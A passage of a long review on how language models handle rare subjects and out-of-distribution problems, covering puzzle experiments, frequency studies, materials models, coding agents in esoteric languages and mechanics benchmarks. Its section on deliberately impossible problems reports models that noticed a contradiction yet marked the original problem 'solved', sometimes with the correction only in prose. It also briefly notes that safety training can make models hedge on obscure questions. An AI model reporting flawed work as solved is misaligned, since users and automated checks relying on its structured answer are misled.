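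Extra depth did not change the threshold either, as models with two, three and ten layers all needed a cap of about 120°. That figure is specific to one kind of task, however. Adding noise to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°, as did switching to yes-or-no answers. For a family of nonlinear rules, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the experimenters drew the weights.

In a further 480 models, Goddard and colleagues varied both the number of distinct training rules, from 4 to 2,048, and the size of the cap. Models trained on too few rules failed on new ones even inside the cap. Models trained on many rules from a narrow cap handled new rules inside the cap but not outside it. Only models trained on many rules from a wide cap succeeded everywhere. If this carries over to biomechanics, recording a thousand more healthy walkers would be like adding rules without widening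 the cap much.

Narrow training has an advantage that helps explain why models specialise. Given only a few examples, the narrow-cap models predicted better than least squares, the standard general method, because they had learned what kind of rule to expect. A statistically ideal learner that assumed every rule came from the training distribution would never settle on a rule outside the cap, whatever the examples indicated. The models that did well outside the cap could do so only because they fell short of this ideal.

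In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) studied a related task in which a model has to work out what an answer would have been if the input had been different. More varied training rules lowered the error on both the training distribution and a different one. Depth did help here. Eight attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between positions) gave a lower error stacked in eight layers than side by side in one. Perhaps depth makes a network calculate more accurately without reducing the variety it needs in training, but neither experiment tests this directly.

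### Learning a rule or the habits of particular words

Test errors show whether a model generalises, but not always what it has learned. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore examined the models' internal workings. Each problem gives the model three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and the model has to supply the next one. The answer is "pen" after "cup dog cup, pen hat" and "hat" after "cup dog dog, pen hat".

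A model can solve such problems with the general rule or with statistics about particular tokens. To tell these apart, Li and Webb recorded the average internal activity at the third token for each pattern. While the model worked on a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average, and did the reverse for ABB problems. If the model represents the pattern separately from the tokens, its answer should change to the other rule's answer.

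The share of answers that flipped rose sharply with the size of the vocabulary. When accuracy first reached 95%, the share was 0% with 50 different tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. A greater variety of patterns also raised it. With 100 tokens, the share was 5% after training on two patterns and 95% after training on ten.

Li and Webb also trained models on data in which each token always played the same role, either A or B, and then tested them with the roles swapped. With 100 tokens, the models scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems but failed on the swapped ones. Models with a much larger vocabulary passed both tests. Elbow exercises have a similar bias, since the biceps usually holds the load while the triceps is relaxed. A model could do well on them by associating "biceps" with the muscle that does the work, and then fail on a person pushing a weight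 overhead.

The design of the network mattered much less than the data. A plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps to reach its top accuracy. Design can still matter, however. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports a comparison task on which a transformer, the usual design for language models, generalised, but a Mamba network of the same size trained on the same worked steps did not.

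Models with small vocabularies eventually switched to the rule, but long after their accuracy had levelled off. With 50 tokens, a model with 86 million parameters took about 6.5 times as long to develop the rule as to reach 95% accuracy. A model with half a million parameters took longer to reach that accuracy, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb think it was too small to use the statistical shortcut. A developer who stops training when the test score looks good may therefore end up with a model that relies on the shortcut, although nobody knows whether large models trained on mixed data behave this way.

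### When variety costs training time

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) found in *Facts in Stats* that variety can also slow learning down. They used 100 artificial facts and ten templates. Each fact is a pair of tokens, such as a made-up name and the thing that belongs with it. A template generates the surrounding text, determining which tokens tend to follow which and where the two halves of the fact go. The researchers varied the share of templates in which each fact appeared, from 10% to 90%, and tested the model on the combinations of fact and template they had left out. Every fact and every template appeared about equally often in all conditions, so only the combinations changed. The test therefore consisted almost purely of new combinations of familiar parts.

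When each fact appeared in only one or two of the ten templates, the models recalled it almost perfectly in those templates. If the templates placed the fact in different positions, the models made severe errors in the remaining templates, and further training did not fix this. If all templates placed the fact in the same position, low variety caused only a slight delay. The amount of variety a model needs therefore depends on what changes between the contexts.

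High variety helped only with enough training. After 3,000 steps, models trained with intermediate variety were best at recalling facts in new templates. By 16,000 steps, the high-variety models had made up for their slow start. Early on, they made errors about as often in familiar templates as in new ones, which suggests that they only needed more training.

The low-variety models had enough capacity to succeed. Behnia and colleagues point out that, at every level of variety, there are parameters that handle every pairing and fit the training data equally well, but low-variety training doesn't find them. In one test, they retrained only the last layer of a model on low-variety data after training the whole model on varied data. It still handled the missing pairings perfectly. Retraining the last layer of a low-variety model on varied data barely helped. When they continued training all layers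 of the model trained on varied data, this time on low-variety data, its performance dropped. The same could happen when a broad model is adapted to a small specialised collection.

Larger models already trained on a lot of text may need much less variety in the new material. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) had a language model memorise 100 invented facts about authors, with a meaningless symbol in place of the words that would normally link the two names. They then fine-tuned it on one of those facts, phrased as an ordinary question. The model then answered the same question correctly for the other facts, and answered new phrasings correctly about 75% of the time. The general approach worked in eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their earlier training presumably included many ways of asking about authors, which would have supplied the variety.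 A short description of a new wrist operation might likewise be enough for a model that has already learned how such operations change moment arms, but the experiment tested only the recall of facts.

### Is chain of thought a mirage?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that it works only on or near the training distribution. If so, it may not help with a rare problem, even if each step is familiar.

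The puzzles apply two operations to strings of four letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. For example, F1 turns APPL into NCCY, and F2 turns NCCY into CCYN. The model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

In one test of a new combination, the training data contained F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice, and the model then had to apply F1 twice. Accuracy fell from 100% on familiar combinations to almost zero. The model typically got the first step right and then copied the most similar sequence from training, so its written reasoning was correct until it gave the wrong answer. In a test of length, a model trained on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter strings right, because it added or dropped letters to make them four letters long. Changing the format of the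 question by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens also lowered accuracy steadily.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, objects in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones. The latest version of the study goes some way towards answering him. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two much larger pretrained models after fine-tuning them on the puzzles:

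| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| Question with 5% noise | 32.3% | 9.96% |
| Question with 30% noise | 1.09% | 0.22% |

The noise results are the hardest to interpret, because removing or replacing a letter of the string changes the question, and the right answer is no longer obvious.

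The results for combinations and length are more convincing, and they show that model size alone doesn't solve the problem. But the large models had been fine-tuned on the same narrow puzzles, with two operations and strings of one length. The sphere and vocabulary experiments would lead us to expect failure with so little variety. The table is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can produce a narrow skill even in a broadly trained model, but weak evidence about a model trained on varied problems.

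Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the test error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. In their proof, this distance is at its maximum when the test contains only combinations absent from training, and the bound then exceeds the largest possible loss. Failure on such a test is therefore consistent with the bound but does not follow from it, as with the older bounds for new domains.

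Much of the lost accuracy returned quickly when examples of the new combination made up only a few ten-thousandths of the fine-tuning data. For unfamiliar strings of letters, accuracy recovered well only if the added examples were close to the test strings. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning extends the training distribution without giving the model a general method. That may be right, but a model that can learn one particular combination from a few examples would still be useful to an engineer who needs it.

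Goedecke also objects that the puzzles require computation rather than reasoning, because there is only one procedure to follow and never a reason to drop a bad approach and try another. This limits what the study can show about open-ended design work, but it matters less for calculating joint forces, where much of the work is following a procedure. He further objects that the study makes no comparison with people, who also do worse outside their own field. That is a fair reply to claims about "real" reasoning, but a wrong muscle force is no more useful to an engineer if people would also get it wrong.

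*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the mirage claim. It describes models that saw a particular operation only in single-step examples. They still used it accurately in sequences of up to nine steps when they wrote out a chain of thought, but their accuracy was consistently poor when they did not. Models trained on three-step chains, or on a mix of three-step and five-step chains, also did well on longer ones, whereas models trained only on single steps got worse as the tests grew longer.

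Results on other tasks are mixed. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, training with written steps led to 92% accuracy on out-of-distribution sorting problems, but models failed on another task with or without the steps. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) reports that a more varied mix of problem sizes in training raised peak accuracy on longer inputs from about 28% to 38%, but most answers were still wrong.

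A pretrained language model that learns a task from examples in the prompt can also make mistakes in its written steps. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) combined two simple tasks, replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. Models usually wrote two steps, but in the second they sometimes performed both operations when only the swap remained. Adding more examples of each simple task worsened performance on the combined task. More material on the parts of a problem therefore does not always help a model with the whole, and may make it harder for the model to recognise what the problem requires.

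### From puzzles to joint forces

In these experiments, variety closed the gap when one rule covered both the training and the test cases and the training data varied in the respect that changed in the test. Adding more rules from the same narrow cap did not help with the far side of the sphere. Likewise, a model trained on the elbow at every angle, but always with one active muscle, has had no variety in the number of active muscles. Adding some two-muscle and three-muscle problems would probably help it more than adding many more angles.

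Engineers can't use these experiments to determine how much variety is enough. On the sphere, the angle between two rules measures exactly how different they are. Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how to measure similarity for more general problems, and nobody knows the equivalent angle between a healthy wrist and one with several bones removed. Engineers therefore can't convert the 120° threshold into a number of patients or papers.

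These puzzles also don't reproduce the long tail. In *Facts in Stats* every fact appears about equally often, and Behnia and colleagues leave noisy, long-tailed and imbalanced data to future work. A real model's training data might include a few hundred documents about a wrist operation and millions about walking. Variety may still help in such a mix, but a rare subject may get too few training steps to reach the stage where variety helps.

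The puzzles also have exact answers that a program can generate without limit. They are therefore a fair model of problems that are rarely documented, or that combine parts in new ways by a known rule, but a poor model of problems where measurements are scarce. An unmeasured tendon position, for example, causes concept shift, and Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers largely failed under concept shift even after varied training. In the sphere experiment, the model could work out a new rule from the 49 solved examples. A surgeon would have to provide equivalent information about the patient, such as a scan or a measured moment arm.

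## Studies that compare performance with how often a subject appears in the data

Outside researchers can count how often a subject occurs in a public training set, test models trained on that set, and see whether accuracy rises with the count. A typical study groups its test questions by count on a logarithmic scale (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and averages the accuracy in each group. Researchers use this method because they can't choose a large commercial model's training data, so they can't repeat the puzzle experiments on one.

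Accuracy may rise with a subject's frequency in the data even if frequency isn't the cause. Rare subjects may be harder, and questions about them may be ambiguous, as the elbow question was without its moment arm. Their answer keys may also contain more mistakes because fewer people have checked them. To rule out these explanations, researchers can give people the same questions, pose one problem in both a common and a rare form, or remove documents from the training data and train again.

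### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to trivia questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions with a program that recognises people, places and things, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

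BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Counts of documents that mentioned only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy less well. For questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, these counts no longer predicted accuracy. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) similarly found that an institution's prominence helped newer models a lot with its name but only weakly with its founding year. Thousands of documents about the biceps may therefore do little to help a model recall a moment arm that only one of them gives.

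Kandpal and colleagues checked whether the rare questions were harder by looking at how well people answered them. People were most accurate on the rarest questions, while the models were least accurate on them. But people had the relevant text in front of them, so their accuracy shows only that the questions were easy to understand and is little evidence of how hard the facts are to remember.

The researchers got better evidence by retraining. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on web text, picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong. This is good evidence that the model learned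 the answers from those documents, but it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by adding ten more documents on a rare subject.

Collecting more text looked unpromising. Fivefold increases in data usually brought small gains, and a different source may not help much either, since five separately collected datasets covered the same questions to very similar degrees (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Larger models did better, but accuracy improved slowly with size. For facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, it rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that line suggests that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction mentions a quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example. Either figure deserves little weight, because the BLOOM models spanned a 300-fold range of sizes and the higher estimate extends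 the line by a further factor of nearly six million.

Retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the question, worked much better. Models given the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer became far more accurate, especially on rare facts, which they then answered better than common ones. Three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search also helped, though the search was slightly worse at finding rare material. Retrieval still depends on someone having written the information down.

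### Rare facts in newer models

In their 2026 survey, Badhe and colleagues treat the link between frequency and accuracy as well established, but note that the field has no agreed definition of rare knowledge. Tests of commercial models have to use a stand-in for frequency because the training data are secret. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the number of views of a Wikipedia page predicted a model's knowledge better than the number of languages in which the page exists.

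The gap between common and rare facts persists in models newer than those Kandpal's group tested. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which scores the factual accuracy of long answers, GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. Wikipedia search results improved the accuracy of smaller models on rare subjects in English, consistent with the earlier retrieval result.

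A model can produce fewer facts about a rare subject without making more mistakes. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of known facts about a subject that a model produced and the share of its statements that were correct. GPT-5.4 produced 47% of the facts for the most popular subjects and 34% for the least popular, but its statements were correct more often for the least popular subjects (69% against 62%). DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on rare subjects by both measures. Popularity made little difference to Llama 4 Scout, which produced under 10% of the facts at every level of popularity.

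*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has stored in its parameters from those it can also recall directly, without reasoning first. Frontier models had stored facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages at rates only about 5 percentage points apart, but the gap in direct recall was far larger. If this is right, extra parameters would do little for many rare facts, because the models have already stored them. The quantization model does not account for facts that are stored but hard to recall, because it treats each unit of knowledge as either learned or not.

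Badhe and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A model may produce a stored fact only if the prompt closely resembles the training text that contained it. Many programs that generate text discard unlikely words at each step, which can remove a correct but rare answer. Training a model to be helpful and safe can also make it hedge on obscure questions.

The subjects of even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages are better documented than much engineering knowledge. Each has at least an encyclopedia article, which other websites often copy or cite. A moment arm value printed once in the appendix of a surgical paper may be absent from both the training data and the model's parameters.

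### Rare objects in images

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues applied the counting method to models that match pictures with captions or generate pictures from text. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test sets and searched five training sets for each one. They counted a picture-caption pair only if a word search found the concept in the caption and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. Both checks were needed because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the training set, the caption and picture shared none of the concepts.

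Across 34 models, performance followed the same pattern:

performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of examples of the concept and a and b are constants for the model and task. Each tenfold increase in examples therefore goes with the same gain. If that gain were 5 points, a concept with 100 examples would need a million to gain 20 points.

The trend held in two checks. The first used models trained after the 50 million images most similar to the test images were removed from a set of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but it was still higher for more frequent concepts. The second used models trained on 30 million artificial images with a deliberately different mix of concepts. If common concepts scored better only because they were easier to recognise, changing which concepts were common should have weakened the trend.

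However, the formula compares different concepts within one model, not the same concept as its examples increase, so the claim that models need exponentially more data to improve on a concept is an inference. Adding a thousand well-chosen pictures of one rare object might improve performance more or less than the formula suggests.

The researchers also built a test from the 290 rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of more common objects. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved. Accuracy on rare objects can therefore rise steadily from one model to the next, even if any single model needs many more examples to improve.

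### Materials with an element left out

In materials science, researchers can test this more cleanly by leaving a subject out of the training data entirely. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) did this in more than 700 tasks, using three databases that each held between 76,000 and about a million materials. The models predicted a crystal's formation energy, the energy difference between a compound and its pure elements. In each task, the researchers withheld all materials with a certain property, such as containing magnesium or having a particular symmetry, and then tested the model on them.

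All of these tests are out-of-distribution by the usual definition, but the models did well on most of them. The study measures accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. In the largest set of tests analysed in detail, each test left one element out of the training data. ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 in 85% of these tests, compared with 68% for a much simpler method based on decision trees. When one symmetry group was left out instead, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in every test.

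These models could predict the behaviour of an element missing from their training data because their inputs describe atoms by general properties, such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. In these inputs, iron lies between manganese and cobalt, whose compounds resemble its own. A language model given text descriptions of the crystals lacked this information because it treats each element's name as a separate token. It did well on ordinary tests but was the worst model in most of the tasks with a missing element.

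Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. The amount of training data didn't explain why, since across elements it was only weakly related to accuracy. To find out what did, Li and colleagues looked at where the test materials lay relative to the training materials in the model's own representation:

1. They trained a model without the chosen element and recorded its internal representation of every material, a long list of numbers.
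2. They compressed these lists to points on a flat map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. They estimated how densely the training materials filled the map around each test material.
4. They classed a test material as outside the training domain if this density was below 0.001.

When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of the magnesium compounds lay inside the domain. When oxygen was left out, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside it. Predictions for those compounds had an R² close to zero, while predictions for the few inside had an R² above 0.9. The method also resolved an earlier dispute about models that were trained on simpler crystals and succeeded on crystals with five or more elements. Of these more complex crystals, 92% lay inside the domain, although other researchers had presented the success as an emergent ability of large models.

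This procedure uses the inputs and the trained model but not the correct answers, so it avoids the circular argument of treating every failure as proof that a problem was out-of-distribution. However, it is imprecise because a flat map distorts distances and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, density doesn't predict the error on each individual material.

As the training set or training time grew, errors fell steadily inside the domain but barely improved or got worse outside it. For example, the researchers trained ALIGNN on materials without hydrogen and increased their number from 10,000 to a million. The model's average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, as it increasingly overestimated their energies. In the sphere experiment, too, more rules from the same cap did not help on the far side.

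Some of these failures would be fairly easy to correct. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were consistently too high but still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. Measurements of a few oxygen compounds would reveal such an offset, but data on a million more compounds without oxygen would not.

### Larger materials models

Newer models predict the forces on individual atoms as well as energies, and their developers aim for broad coverage of chemistry. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, trained three such designs on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures. More data reduced the error both on ordinary test cases and on a second database with a different mix of materials. This doesn't contradict the hydrogen result, because the second database also used different calculation settings and the researchers don't consider it a controlled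 out-of-distribution test.

The study also compared ten ways of choosing the training structures. At a given size, models did better when the chemistry of the training set more closely matched that of the test set (rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.89 between mismatch and relative error). Picking structures evenly across chemical formulas slightly hurt one design on ordinary test cases but clearly helped it on the second database. Picking structures to be as different as possible in a model's internal representation was often worse than picking at random. Variety seems to help when it covers what the user will need, but choosing structures only for variety can waste part of a limited training set.

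A model trained on plenty of data can also fail if that data has gaps in coverage. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested how well models predict the energy needed to split a crystal, which depends on the energies of both the solid interior and the new surface. Models trained on a broad dataset had an R² above 0.88. One trained on a large dataset of catalyst surfaces had an R² of −2.56, probably because that dataset contained no solid interiors. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) reports that early general models, trained mostly on solid interiors, predicted surface energies poorly. One of them could still run a stable simulation of liquid water, despite being trained mainly on crystals.

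New combinations remain difficult for models even after broad training. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested models on five tasks that required simulating unfamiliar molecules. Most models succeeded on the task that extended chains of known fragments. On the other four, errors were often ten times as large as on familiar molecules, and fine-tuned general models did not perform meaningfully better than models trained from scratch.

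### Carrying out a rare procedure

Recalling a moment arm is a different ability from using it correctly in a calculation. Kandpal's group tested only the recall of facts, so their results don't show whether frequency matters as much for other tasks. Badhe and colleagues mention a medical study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. This suggests that recalling symptoms isn't the only difficulty, but some of the misses may reflect ambiguity, since several diseases can fit the same symptoms.

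Programming languages allow a better comparison, because researchers can pose the same problem in a common language and a rare one. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and asked five models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages that people invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck programs use only eight symbols, which move along and change a row of memory cells. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The study measured rarity by the number of public code repositories labelled with each language. Python had about 685,000.

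The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the full documentation in the prompt. Three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 points. The comparison rules out the problems as the cause of the gap, but not the difficulty of the languages, which their inventors made awkward on purpose. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation because models can solve olympiad mathematics. They concede that proving this would require an invented language whose frequency in the training data researchers could control.

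A follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, produced different results. They gave models the same problems in four of the languages but let them work as agents, which could edit files, keep their earlier work and run programs any number of times. An agent could submit each program up to three times and received only the number of hidden tests passed as feedback. The table compares the share of problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved in the two studies.

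| Language | Public repositories | Up to five attempts with error messages | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The low scores in the first study therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on what the model could do in a rare language. They didn't follow the repository counts closely either, since Befunge-98 had the best score with far fewer repositories than Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra had read the 0% score in Whitespace as a sign of scarce training data, yet even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved 81% of the Whitespace problems as an agent. The main obstacle was probably having to write a long string of invisible characters directly into an answer.

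The strongest agents often avoided writing the rare language by hand. They wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, then ran that code and corrected the Python. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29 Brainfuck problems solved out of 80, and Opus from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for writing the generators, so the advantage came from organising the work in a familiar language. But even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved far more than the 5 problems it solved in the first study, which suggests that unlimited test runs also helped.

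Weaker agents could not adopt the method from a description alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems without help and 12 with written advice on the method. With a small library of working Python tools, which contained no solutions, it solved 64. Haiku improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library. Scores on common tasks would not have revealed these differences. The six agents scored within 7 points of one another on a standard test of repairing Python software, but their scores on the rare languages spanned 88 points.

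A strong agent may therefore need few examples of a rare procedure if it can restate the work in familiar terms and check each attempt. Much of biomechanics can be restated this way, since a model can write the equations for forces and moments in Python. Checking the results is harder. A Brainfuck interpreter shows within seconds what a program does, but a simulator can only calculate the force in a reconstructed wrist from assumed moment arms and muscle properties.

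## Tests of current models on mechanics problems and engineering projects

The strongest models of late 2026 solve most well-posed mechanics problems (those that give enough information to determine a single correct answer), including difficult ones that combine several textbook theories. They do much worse on whole engineering projects, where the best average score in a recent test was about 51%. Projects are probably rarer in training data than exercises, because firms seldom publish their drawings and calculations. But projects are longer and have more requirements, which could also explain the lower scores.

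### Mechanics problems with checked answers

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models without tools on two sets of mechanics problems. Thirteen of the models took the first set, which has 52 problems that each involve a single topic, such as the buckling of a heated column. Eleven of them solved at least 45 problems, and four solved all 52.

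The second set has 25 problems in which two kinds of behaviour interact. In one group, a steel beam partly yields under load after one of its supports has sunk. In another, a beam rests on ground that can push it up but can't hold it down. The other groups involve a curved strip that snaps through to the opposite shape, a turbine disk that stretches permanently in a spin test, and a disk that fits tightly on a shaft but can work loose at high speed. Each problem has five or six quantities to calculate, and a solution counted only if all of them were correct to within 1%, or up to 5% for quantities that are very sensitive to the input data.

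On this second set of 25 problems, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved every problem, and five other models solved at least 22. Another five solved between 13 and 19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none. With so few problems, the ranking near the top is uncertain, since a score of 23 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 75% to 98%. Repeated runs showed differences between some of the top models. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems in each of three runs, whereas GPT-6-Sol solved 23 in its first run but only 16 of the problems every time.

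The answer keys are unusually reliable. Yang and Wang solved each problem with two programs that use different numerical methods, and kept it only if the results agreed to one part in a million. They also discarded problems whose wording allowed a second reading with a noticeably different answer. Both programs start from the same equations, so their agreement can't rule out a mistake in those equations. For three of the five groups, the researchers therefore ran 62 further checks with OpenSees, an open-source structural simulator, and found no failures.

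Like the new combinations discussed earlier, these problems use theories that are in standard textbooks but are seldom needed together in one exercise. The middle group's scores fell from the first set to the second, which is consistent with difficulty in combining the theories. However, Yang and Wang chose most of the problem types because Claude Sonnet 5 had failed trial versions, and excluded one type because the model had succeeded. They also didn't count how often the combinations appear in training data. GPT-6-Astra, the best model, solved all 77 problems in the two sets, so its scores didn't fall.

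### A shortcut that gets the force right and the moment wrong

In Yang and Wang's detailed counts, only 9 of the five models' 45 errors matched a named shortcut, and 7 of those came from Sonnet 5. These counts only weakly support their description of the middle group's wrong answers as mostly recognisable textbook shortcuts. Still, the shortcut Sonnet 5 used most often shows how a familiar method can fail on a less familiar problem.

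It concerns the curved strip. The strip has length L, clamps at both ends, and a height of h in the middle, so it looks like a low arch:

y₀ = (h/2) · (1 − cos(2πx/L))

Pressing down on the middle flattens the arch, and the clamps squeeze it lengthwise. The resistance grows to a maximum, and then the strip jumps to its inverted shape. Some mechanical switches work this way. The task is to find the force at which the strip becomes unstable and the bending moment at the clamps, among other quantities.

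The shortcut assumes that the strip keeps its cosine shape and only changes in height. This leaves a single unknown, which makes the problem easy to solve by hand. The simplest related case, a flat strip with a small deflection d in the middle, shows where the assumption goes wrong. If E is the stiffness of the material and I measures the cross-section's resistance to bending, the exact and approximate results are:

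| Quantity | Exact | Assuming a cosine shape | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force in the middle | 192 EId/L³ | 194.8 EId/L³ | 1.5% too high |
| Moment at the clamps | 24 EId/L² | 19.7 EId/L² | 18% too low |

The force depends on the bending energy of the whole strip, which changes little if the assumed shape is slightly wrong. The moment at the clamps depends on the curvature at one point, where the true strip bends more sharply than a cosine. The error in the moment is larger in the arch, because even a small deflection there requires a large force, and the bending that the shortcut leaves out grows with the force. In one of Yang and Wang's trial problems, the shortcut gave a force within 0.3% of the correct value but a clamp moment that was off by 68%.

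The shortcut would have passed a test graded only on the force. Grading a joint calculation only on its total force carries the same risk. We would also expect a model to use a common method outside its valid range if it had seen the simple case many times and the harder one rarely. But nine matches, most of them from one model, are too few to establish that rarity usually causes errors in this way.

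### Problems made impossible on purpose

Yang and Wang also wrote 30 pairs of problems in which one version is valid and the other is physically impossible because of a single changed value or claim. In one pair, the loads on the beam that rests on the ground must lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a matching gauge reading, while the flawed version has a reading of 2.84 mm downwards. The models had to report each problem as "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

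Three recent models (Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) gave 90 replies to the flawed versions, and in 12 of those replies the model did not reject the problem. In all 12 it stated the contradiction, but in 11 it then answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". In eight of those 11, it ignored the gauge and correctly calculated how far the beam would lift. A person who read the whole reply would see the correction, but in five cases it appeared only in the prose, outside the structured answer that a program would read.

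Rejecting flawed problems is partly a separate ability from solving valid ones. GPT-5.5 solved only 16 of the 25 problems in the second set but rejected 28 of the 30 flawed versions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7. On 14 of the 30 flawed versions, Sonnet 5 made the calculation that shows the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The results also varied between runs and with the answer form. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed versions in its first three runs but only 12 in a later run, although it still solved 28 of the 30 valid ones. It rejected all 30 when the answer form replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and included the type of defect and a reason. With the new form, however, the number of valid problems solved fell from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5. Since changing the answer form eliminated Opus 5's missed rejections, a lack of mechanics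 knowledge was probably not their main cause.

In biomechanics, rejecting a problem because its data are inconsistent would often be the wrong response. Real recordings are seldom fully consistent, which is why OpenSim uses residual forces, and a model that refused every inconsistent recording would be of little use. An engineer needs the model to correct the inconsistency and report the correction clearly, but an answer format that allows only "solved" or "cannot solve" has no option for this.

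### How many errors belong to the test

Low scores on well-known physics tests seem to contradict the strong results on mechanics problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, investigated by having physicists review questions from six of these tests. The reviewers distinguished between three causes of a wrong mark:

- **Model error:** the question and the answer key are sound, but the model's answer is wrong.
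- **Grader error:** the model's answer is right, but the grading program rejects it.
- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the answer key is wrong.

In one grader error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key had (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity, but the grading program gave the model no credit. In one benchmark error, a multiple-choice question asked how long an electron was in flight but gave no distance, speed or times.

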